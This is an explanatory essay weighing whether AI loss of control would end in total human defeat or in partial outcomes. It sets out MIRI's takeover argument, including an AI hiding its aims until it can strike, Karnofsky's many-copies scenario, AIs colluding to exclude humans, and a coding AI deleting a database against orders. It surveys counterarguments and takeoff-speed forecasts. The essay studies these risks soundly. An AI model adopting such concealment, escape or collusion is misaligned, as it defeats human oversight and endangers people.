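# Whether AI Loss of Control Tends Toward All-or-Nothing Outcomes

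## What would count as an all-or-nothing outcome

AI loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions. One example would be an AI that had copied itself to servers in several countries and kept running after its developer ordered it to stop. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and what form it would take. Some expect any serious contest between people and a far more capable AI to end in complete victory for one side. Others expect messier results, such as attacks that fail, or AIs that bargain with people and end up with a share of power.

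The worry centres on misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single system that planned better than the best generals and programmed better than the best engineers might qualify, if it did as well at nearly everything else. Takeover means that misaligned AIs come to hold effectively all power, whether by force, by deception or by accumulating it. It would have happened if the AIs running the world's armies and power plants stopped taking orders and nobody could make them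 resume.

Writers use these terms loosely, especially "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of definitions written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a much lower bar. The code's definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which read literally could include an AI that cheats on a test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of the 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets a far higher bar. In Carlsmith's definition, AIs that nobody intended to seek power have become the dominant actors on the planet, and humans are sidelined or dead. This amounts to takeover,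 but Carlsmith avoids that word because it suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AIs with different aims could end up with all the power without any plot, just as humans became the dominant species without any one group ruling the world.

### Two peaks and little between

The all-or-nothing claim is that once AI contests human control, outcomes cluster at two extremes, with humans either keeping control or losing effectively all of it. Let *h* be the share of control that people still hold when the contest is over, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Someone who accepts the claim puts nearly all the probability close to *h* = 0 and *h* = 1.

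The claim can hold however the probability is divided between the two peaks. A forecaster who gives AI a 1% chance of winning everything and a 99% chance of winning nothing accepts it as fully as one who gives those outcomes 90% and 10%. Two forecasters can also agree on the average *h* but disagree on the claim. The average is one half for a forecaster who gives total victory and total defeat a 50% chance each, and also for one who is certain that people and AIs will end up with half each.

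In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about a world that already runs largely on AI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two equilibria that make the two peaks concrete. In one, humans are basically in control and each AI behaves because the other AIs would crush any that rebelled. In the other, humans have no control and no AI holds back, because each expects the rest to join in. When a listener asked whether AIs might take over a single country first, such as North Korea, Christiano said he would be surprised to see a country fall that way, though he allowed that AIs with small, short-lived aims would fail in small and visible ways.

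One can believe that outcomes are all-or-nothing without believing the same of alignment, the effort to give AIs the goals their developers intend, and vice versa. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" but add that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic. They accept that an AI's goals can be partly right while doubting that this would lead to a partly good outcome.

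### Four questions that often run together

People who call an outcome "total" may mean that AIs gain effectively all power, that they gain it too quickly for anyone to respond, that nobody survives, or that people can never reverse the loss. On each of these four measures, anything less counts as partial here, down to no loss at all. The all-or-nothing claim is about how much power AIs gain, but reversibility also matters because it distinguishes a lasting outcome from a temporary one. The claim doesn't require a rapid takeover or human extinction, although the most familiar pictures of takeover include both.

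Power is the hardest of the four to measure, because the word has two meanings. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes *power over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, from *power to*, the ability to carry out a broad range of actions. If one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something by definition. But more than one party can gain *power to* at once. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and able to do more, and the patients may be able to do more too.

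This matters because the usual argument that AIs will seek power concerns power to do things, which money, energy and technology provide for almost any goal. It does not follow that humans would lose any power. Bales calls that inference an equivocation and then considers what further steps could support it. AIs might take scarce resources, use their new abilities to gain power over people, or change the physical world in ways that are bad for people. Each step is an empirical claim, and Bales considers the case for the most radical versions speculative.

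Bales distinguishes three losses for humans: domination (being subject to illegitimate power), incapacitation (no longer being able to obtain food and shelter, form friendships and build good lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity no longer influencing the course of civilisation). An AI could disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. Since the all-or-nothing claim is about control, domination and disenfranchisement bear on it most directly. Incapacitation is closer to the question of who survives, and how well.

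How long a takeover lasts depends on when one starts counting. Carlsmith places takeovers on a spectrum, from an AI that escapes a secure laboratory and seizes everything to AIs that go rogue only after people have handed them the companies, the courts and the armies. In the second case, the handover might take decades and the seizure a day. Humans may lose the ability to regain control before anything visible has happened, which is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem."

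Human extinction would permanently end human control, but people could also lose control and survive. Whether AIs that had taken control would let people live is a separate dispute. Bales gives one reason to expect loss of control and extinction to go together: people who care whether humanity continues make many of today's decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides a phrase from Bengio and colleagues into two cases, one where regaining control is extremely costly and one where it is impossible. In the first case, the paper argues, people need plans for containing the AI and recovering afterwards. In the second, such plans are useless and only prevention helps. Gruetzemacher links the impossible cases to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination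 if it chooses. These cases need not end in extinction, and range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

### Five test cases

The table applies the four questions to five imagined futures. "Open" marks a question that the description of the case does not settle.

| Case | Power | Speed | Survival | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seizes one country overnight; people run the rest | partial | total | partial | partial |
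| An AI's bid for power kills millions, and people shut it down within weeks | partial (none kept) | partial | partial | partial |
| People live safely under AIs that decide everything of consequence, for good | total | open | partial (no deaths) | total |
| Over decades people hand every important decision to AIs, without resistance, until they cannot take them back | total | partial | partial (no deaths) | total |
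| Two AIs divide the world and exclude humans | total | open | open | total |

An AI might have total power inside one country and none outside it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control always depends on who holds it and at what level, so one group can lose it while another does not. Measured across the world, the loss in this case is partial, and Carlsmith does not count the loss of a fraction of civilisation as a full loss of control. Whether the case contradicts the all-or-nothing claim depends on how long it lasts. If the AI holds the country for a month, and then either conquers the rest of the world or loses to an invasion, the partial loss was only a temporary stage. If it still holds the country a century later, and people are secure everywhere else, the outcome is partial. The all-or-nothing claim would be false if futures like that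 were likely enough.

The failed bid is rated "partial" four times, and its death toll falls between the extremes, but it is an extreme outcome in terms of control because people end up in charge. Someone can therefore expect either people or AI to end up with almost all the control, while thinking that the number of casualties could fall anywhere in a very wide range. The human victory is less complete under the definition that Chin and colleagues prefer, where control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose this kind of control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, a government that has defeated the AI but can no longer feed its cities has lost much of its control in this sense.

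In the reverse case, humans lose all power but nobody dies. Bales describes a version in which people keep most of Earth while AIs hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This could happen because the AIs care a little about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough that taking Earth isn't worth the risk. Bales counts humanity as largely disenfranchised here, but leaves somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word when people can still run a flourishing society. The case is hard to place on any measure of *h*, because people would hold practically none of the galaxy's resources but might make nearly all the decisions that shape human lives. The same future can therefore fall at either peak, depending on what *h* measures, and two people who classify it differently may agree about what will happen.

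Researchers disagree about whether the slow handover counts as a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passively ceded control and AIs that actively undermine control. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the passive kind but focus on the active kind. Carlsmith excludes voluntary transfers, provided the AIs never go rogue. Gruetzemacher classifies long overdependence on AI as an accidental but recoverable loss of control, which would change the last entry in that row to "partial". The all-or-nothing claim applies only once AI contests human control, which does not happen in the slow handover. So although the handover ends with *h* near 0, it is not evidence that contests end that way. Such processes, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, need separate treatment.

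If two AIs divide the world, whether the outcome is all-or-nothing depends on whose power one counts, since people have lost everything but neither AI has won everything. The claim is about human control, so this case counts as "all" even though the world is multipolar, with several centres of power and none able to dominate the rest. Carlsmith makes the same point about larger numbers of rogue AIs, which may fight and trade among themselves and still hold all the power. Someone who predicts partial outcomes because there will be many rival AIs would therefore also have to show that the rivalry leaves people a share of power, for instance because, as Bales suggests, they could ally with some AIs against others. If such an alliance were possible, the "total" rating under reversibility would also be in doubt.

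### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to grade outcomes by collecting scenarios that other researchers had imagined. They searched 130 works for passages that explained in detail how an AI could bring about some result, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from governance documents. This left 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost in dollars.

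They wanted to place each scenario on two axes: severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Economic cost served as the stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale that assigns 0 to a cost of $1 and 100 to a cost of $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Two thresholds then divide the graph into three degrees:

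- **Deviation** covers harm that people can contain easily and cheaply. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a score of 62, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. A real example is the coding AI that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to pull the systems offline.
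- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, notably human extinction.

None of the 12 scenarios fell under deviation. Eight were bounded: two engineered pandemics, two critical infrastructure failures, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The other four were strict, and all four were extinction scenarios.

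Two thirds of the scenarios thus lie in the region that the all-or-nothing claim seems to imply should be almost empty, but this is not evidence against the claim.

The count covers scenarios that authors chose to describe in detail, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is. More importantly, bounded scenarios are by definition ones that people can eventually contain. If people do contain one, *h* returns close to 1, as it does after the failed bid that kills millions, so a scenario can cause a middling amount of harm and still end in a complete human victory.

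The selection of outcomes also skews the graph. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the graph omits both the case where humans are safe but powerless and the case of a slow handover. Yet they describe their upper threshold as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense", which fits both cases well.

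All 12 scenarios lie on the diagonal because each has a single cost estimate that is used for both axes. The graph therefore cannot distinguish a brief catastrophe from a mild but permanent loss, which is the distinction that matters most for the five test cases. The choice of scale also affects how severe the scenarios look. The least costly one, at $30 billion, scores 71 out of 100 on the logarithmic axis, but would score about 0.005 on a linear axis with the same maximum, which is indistinguishable from no harm.

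## The argument for a total and quick victory, and who disputes it

The best-known case for expecting AI to win completely comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in August 2025, contains most of it, and the web pages that accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fill in the rest. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't step in soon. As a list of premises about a misaligned superintelligence, the argument runs as follows:

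1. AI will far exceed human ability.
2. It will hide its aims until it can win.
3. No rival will be able to stop it.
4. It will want everything.
5. Nothing will undo its victory.

MIRI supports the first premise by arguing that nothing about human intelligence makes it a ceiling. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but an AI company can connect ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and doing about 200 years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time, so technology might not advance 10,000 times as fast. But it expects a superintelligence to plan so carefully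 that it needs few tests, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that it can build and test quickly.

The second premise requires only ordinary cunning, because an AI that people could still shut down would gain nothing by announcing that it meant to oppose them. MIRI therefore expects such an AI to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. Whether waiting is the AI's best choice depends on how its chances of winning change over time.

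The rivals in the third premise include both people and other AIs. MIRI argues that an AI could prepare many attacks on people at once and would need only one to succeed. If one cautious company noticed the danger and stopped, other companies would carry on. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a web page for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a hard call" whether a single AI would come to dominate the others. They argue that people would lose everything either way, as long as no rival intervened on their behalf. Several AIs might inspect one another's minds to check who would keep a promise, or jointly build a successor that they all trusted, and humans could do neither. The AIs could then divide the world without including people, much as farmers respect one another's property while taking eggs from their hens.

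The fourth premise rests on the idea that more resources and fewer obstacles help with almost any goal. An AI might want the matter and energy that people live on, or it might remove people because they could build a second AI with different goals. Even if it didn't see people as a threat, the waste heat from its industry could make Earth uninhabitable within months. Some economists base their hopes on comparative advantage, the principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, as when people turned surplus horses into glue after the invention of the car.

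MIRI defends the fifth premise, that the AI's victory would be permanent, less than the others because it mostly follows from them. Dead people cannot retake power, and an AI that wanted everything would not leave survivors the means to resist. If the AI did let people live and keep their own factories and laboratories, permanence would need a separate argument.

### Which premises make the victory total, and which make it quick

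"Quick" can describe the time an AI takes to become strong enough to win, or the time between its first open move and the end. The first kind of speed follows from the first premise and the ease of copying software. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all, and that doing it at enormous scale soon follows. If an AI could take over the world given a million copies of itself, a million copies would probably be running before long. The second kind follows from the second premise. An AI that prepared in secret for ten years might still win within a day of showing itself.

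A victory can be quick in either sense without being total. For example, an AI could seize one continent in an afternoon and have no goal that required taking the rest. The table shows what could happen if one of the five premises failed and the other four held.

| Premise that fails | What could happen instead |
|---|---|
| 1. AI far exceeds human ability | AIs near human level win by numbers, or cannot win at all |
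| 2. It hides until it can win | It attacks too early and people defeat it, perhaps after heavy losses |
| 3. No rival can stop it | AIs that side with people hold it in check, and control stays divided |
| 4. It wants everything | It takes what it needs and leaves people the rest |
| 5. Nothing undoes its victory | People lose everything for a time and later recover |

The all-or-nothing claim depends most on the third and fourth premises, because someone who rejects either one expects a lasting division of power. Someone who rejects the second premise expects more failed bids, but a failed bid leaves people in charge, which is one of the two extremes the claim predicts.

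An argument with five steps can also be weaker than it seems. If the premises were independent and equally likely, each would have to be about 98% likely for there to be a 90% chance that all five hold. But the premises depend on each other, because an AI that was far enough ahead would find it easier to hide, defeat rivals and keep what it had won. Accepting a strong version of the first premise therefore means accepting much of the rest.

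Readers of *The Problem* argued in the comments about how much the speed of AI progress matters. One critic objected to MIRI's statement that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. The critic pointed out that in chess, essay writing and coding, AI had either taken years to go from competent to unbeatable or had not yet done so. A defender of the essay admitted that the passage was exaggerated but asked whether three years of near-human AI would change the conclusion. The critic thought it would make takeover about a third as likely, and that an argument that left out those years was missing important steps.

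Another reply compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from infancy. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, the city can't learn how it treats people it could easily kill until it is strong enough to kill them. The critic answered that a change of conditions does not by itself make past experience useless, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. If the dragon comparison is right, however, a slow rise in ability could still end in total defeat. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) includes both a fast and a slow route in its outline of the usual argument. AIs might destroy humanity rapidly, or they might gradually gain control of the future because they were better than people at acquiring power and resources.

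### Defeat by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reaches a total defeat without the first premise. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay from the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely could do, and does it no better. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Once training is over, its developer can use the same computing power to run a great many copies:

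number of copies = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy needs for a year

Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that several hundred million copies of a system built around 2036 could be run. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. For comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of the model GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, though they doubt that an instance is much like a person.

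Karnofsky answers several objections. If people tried to switch off the servers, the AIs might recruit human allies to rent others, or deceive a company about what its own machines were doing. A balance of power among many companies and governments with AI would not protect people if the AIs sided with one another rather than with their owners. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together.

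The essay assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. Karnofsky states this assumption and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. Without superintelligence, the argument depends more on the third premise. If no AI is cleverer than a capable person, and half the copies stay loyal, the rebels have no obvious advantage in skill or numbers.

### The contrary case, premise by premise

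The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the first premise, or at least its suddenness, since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Various people would improve various technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would help with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Someone who holds this view can still expect machines to become far more capable than people, but would think it less likely that a single system gets there first and alone.

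Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has. Hospitals, companies and governments change their habits slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, even if laboratories improve the technology much faster. They also object to comparing AI with an unaided human, since people will have powerful tools, including AI.

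Their essay also bears on the second premise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it an important one, and that a system without common sense would fail. This is a good reason to expect testing to expose clumsy AIs. It is much less reassuring about an AI that understands why people are testing it, because such an AI could behave well in every minor job in order to get an important one.

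The AI pioneer Yann LeCun disputes the third premise, arguing that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct this argument from a podcast interview. LeCun also expects people to have AI assistants that screen out manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter screens email. But widespread AI protects people only if the AIs stay on their owners' side and do not make the kind of bargain among themselves that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

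Grace mainly disputes the fourth premise. Wanting to control everything is typical of a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of success, given its beliefs. Useful AIs might not be like this. A system that worked to make Walmart profitable could plan and forecast like a good executive without considering whether to take over the world to raise sales. If maximisers tend to cause damage in pursuit of their goals, buyers might even insist on systems like the Walmart one, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

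MIRI answers that solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which will abandon any plan but always plays to win. An AI that ran a large engineering project would need the same persistence, and people who interfered would become obstacles like any other. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI can be good enough at long projects to threaten humanity and still pass up many opportunities to advance its goal. Grace thinks the economic pressure towards maximisers may be weak, and points out that nobody has measured how strong it would have to be to cause a disaster.

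Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's goals would be catastrophic. People's values differ, so a range of values is acceptable. An AI that learned from many examples might end up within that range, just as image generators trained on photographs seldom produce a face without a nose. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have learned the intended goals. If Grace is right about the rest, an AI could still gain complete control but use it well.

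Matthew Barnett, formerly a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argues that even AIs with quite different goals from ours would usually do better by compromise than by conquest. If their abilities grow gradually, there could be a long period in which no AI is stronger than everyone else combined. During that period, attempting a takeover would be risky, while honest work could make AIs far richer than people. Barnett thinks human weakness would make people easy to defeat but would also give AIs little reason to do it, just as a billionaire gains no security by robbing a minimum-wage worker.

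AIs would also own property, and seizing everything humans owned would weaken the rules that protected that property. Barnett compares this to pensions. Societies do not confiscate the savings of people over 80, partly because everyone else would wonder who was next. An AI would likewise have reason to expect that newer models will eventually make it obsolete.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would see themselves as next. On their page about the rule of law, they note that humans have long respected property within their own group while ignoring the claims of animals and people from other cultures. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by scurrying across a board with the options written on it. Even without knowing how the arrangement would end, one can predict that the humans would soon have the real power.

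Even if Barnett is right, people might keep little control. AIs could peacefully come to own 99.99% of the universe while every human became far richer than anyone is today. As in Bales's example of the divided galaxy, whether people had lost would depend on what one measured. The all-or-nothing claim would not apply, because there would be no contest for control.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, fall between the two camps. They argue that under present law, humans and misaligned AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Each side's best strategy is then to permanently disempower the other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose changing these incentives by giving AIs economic rights, so that both sides could profit from a long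 series of small trades and would lose that profit by going to war. For this to work, people must have something to sell that is worth more to AIs than what the AIs could take by force. MIRI argues, by comparing people with horses, that they would not.

### How opinion is spread

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the "all-or-nothing" view as common among people who expect superintelligence. This view, which is broader than a claim about contests for control, holds that if alignment fails, humanity is permanently disempowered, and that if it succeeds, people can use AI to solve all their other problems. The paper argues that people should prepare for much else, including new weapons and AI-enabled dictatorships.

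How many researchers hold such views is hard to say. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, come closest to measuring it, though their figures are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and then to divide 100% among six explanations:

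- **"Superintelligence"**, in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people and takes control.
- **"What failure looks like", part 1**, in which many AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure and people gradually lose influence.
- **"What failure looks like", part 2**, in which AIs that seek influence spread through society and eventually escape control.
- **War** that developments in AI helped to bring about.
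- **Deliberate misuse** of AI outside such a war.
- **Other scenarios.**

On average, respondents considered the five named scenarios about equally likely. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of them and 20% for "other", while the means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The typical respondent gave the three scenarios in which misaligned AIs take control a combined 50%. Despite the similar averages, individual respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

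In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", the sudden scenario, since they began working in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents had not necessarily come to doubt a fast takeoff, because they might have thought that something else would go wrong first. The survey question also assumed a catastrophe, so it could not record how often respondents expected partial outcomes such as a failed bid, a standoff or a bargain.

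Larger surveys have drawn criticism for including even less detail about how a catastrophe would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a survey by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts. Van Erven complained that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the AI could do or when. Grace replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers considered the risk a concern. Even if we knew that, we would still know little about whether they expect the end to be sudden or think people might lose only some of their control.

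Koçak and colleagues examined people's reasons instead, in a study whose first version appeared in December 2025. They used language models to analyse guests' remarks about AI in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including arguments by guests who had never met, and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the two sides settled everything else. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled arguments without reservation.

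On existential risk, the sample contained 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts another 26%, both well above what the frequency of such premises in the arguments would predict. Current facts accounted for 19%, about half the expected share, and value judgements for 11%. The guests mostly agreed about what AI was like at the time and that extinction would be bad, but disagreed about what would happen next. These are percentages of disagreements, not of people. Each conclusion also appears in many pairs, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts.

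The study is most informative about takeoff where it compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. It traces their dispute to three questions. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The second is whether a wide range of well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. LeCun expects so and Yampolskiy denies it, which amounts to a dispute over the fifth premise. The third is whether the long history of people inventing countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to irreversible harms. Four of their other disagreements stem from the first question and would disappear if they agreed on how quickly AI will improve.

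## How takeoff speed sets the size of the lead

An AI that is three months ahead of its rivals may be slightly better than they are or outclass them completely, depending on how much AI improves in three months. Takeoff speed therefore matters most for the premise that no rival could stop a misaligned AI. A short lead leaves others close enough to resist when progress is slow, but it can put an AI far beyond anything people could use against it when progress is fast.

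### Two measures of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Forecasters often measure it by the time between capability milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses four. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the automated coder, and Eli Lifland explains the others in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded earlier in 2026:

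- An *automated coder* is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is better than people at both coding and deciding which experiments to run.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A *superintelligence* is further ahead of the best human than the best human is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.

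In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by world economic output instead. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than growth at any time in history. Output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double.

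Milestones track the strongest AI, even if only one company can use it. Economic growth depends on how much everyone else has used earlier AIs, so it is a better guide to how well equipped the rest of the world is when the strongest AI arrives.

Neither measure shows when a takeoff will begin, since a short one could start in 2027 or 2047. Lifland nevertheless expects early takeoffs to be fast. If automating coding takes only a little more computing and research, getting from there to superintelligence will probably take only a little more as well.

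### From a lead in months to a gap in ability

To compare AIs from different months, forecasters use effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI, multiplied by an allowance for better algorithms and data. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for the same result counts as much as twice the number of chips. If effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, a lead of *t* months gives the leader an advantage of

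ratio = 10^(*g* × *t* / 12)

The table compares growth of tenfold a year with growth of about 300,000-fold (5.5 orders of magnitude) a year, which would be a very fast takeoff.

| Lead | Tenfold a year | 5.5 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Three months | 1.8 | 24 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 560 |

At the slower rate, a one-month lead gives a company about the same advantage as having a fifth more chips. At the faster rate, it is equivalent to having almost three times as many chips, and a three-month lead cubes that ratio.

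The same arithmetic applies to supervision. If people use an older AI they trust to help check the newest one, and the older AI is three months behind, the gap between them is 1.8 at the slower rate and 24 at the faster one.

The formula assumes that the lead stays the same length, but theft could shorten it. In *AI 2027*, China is far behind the leading American company until it steals that company's model, which cuts the gap to a few months.

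Having 24 times as much compute as a rival also doesn't mean having 24 times as much power. Compute that grows tenfold a year takes about 16 months to grow 24-fold, so the fast takeoff turns a three-month lead into the equivalent of a 16-month lead at the slower pace. That is a large gap in AI, but it doesn't imply that a company with this year's models could defeat a country that had only last year's.

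Part of the reason is that getting better at one task soon helps less, because something else becomes the bottleneck. Lifland recalls that in the AI Futures Project's model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up AI research only about 15-fold, because the coders would be waiting for experiments and for good ideas about what to test. Similarly, a brilliant military planner would still need ships. Power also depends on what each side already has, and people start with nearly all the armies, factories and legal authority. How much more capable than people an AI would need to be to overcome that advantage is a separate question.

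### How AI research could feed on itself

Growth of several orders of magnitude a year would almost certainly require AIs to do most of the research that improves AI. The AI Futures model describes how this could happen. In its simplest version, the company gets no new chips, and progress goes round a loop:

1. *Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. An AI with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same computing power.
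2. Taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives *research effort*, the amount of useful research done in a given time.
3. Effort accumulates over time into a *research stock*.
4. A larger stock makes software more efficient, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold gain in efficiency requires the stock to grow by β orders of magnitude.
5. More efficient software produces a more capable AI with better taste. Each tenfold gain in efficiency raises research effort by *m* orders of magnitude.

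Everything then depends on whether effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery. Each tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much new research as the one before, but the AIs do research 10^*m* times as fast. So

time for the next tenfold gain = time for the last one × 10^(β − *m*)

Growth is faster than exponential whenever *m* exceeds β. Suppose β is 1 and the first tenfold gain takes six months. If *m* is also 1, every later gain takes six months too, which is exponential growth. If *m* is 1.3, each gain takes half as long as the last, so the second takes three months and the third takes six weeks. The whole series would fit into a year if nothing stopped it, although Lifland expects research taste to have a limit. If *m* is 0.7, each gain takes twice as long as the last, and the loop slows down even though AIs are doing all the work.

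These values are only examples, and the real ones are hard to measure. The AI Futures Project estimates *m* partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and partly from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. It estimates β by fitting the model to the history of AI since the early 2010s. The full model also includes growth in computing power and treats coding separately from taste.

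Such forecasts are easy to get wrong. An earlier version, published with *AI 2027*, didn't account for faster researchers using up the easy discoveries sooner. It assumed that an AI that made researchers twice as fast would also double the pace of software progress from then on. Correcting this was one of the main reasons the group's forecasts for automated coding moved later.

In the interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for the time from automated coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years, perhaps slightly more. A three-month lead would be an eighth of a two-year takeoff but only a fortieth of a ten-year one. Subtracting one median forecast date from another can overstate how long takeoff will last. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI were about three years apart, but the median time between them was only about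 1.25 years. Each forecast has a long tail of late dates, and adding one tail to another pushes the later median back.

### Experiments and factories as limits

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a similar forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. His median expectation is that the year after AIs match the top human experts at AI research will bring four or five years' worth of AI progress. If an ordinary year of progress is tenfold, that is four to five orders of magnitude, and a lead of three months would put a developer ahead by a factor of 10 to 18.

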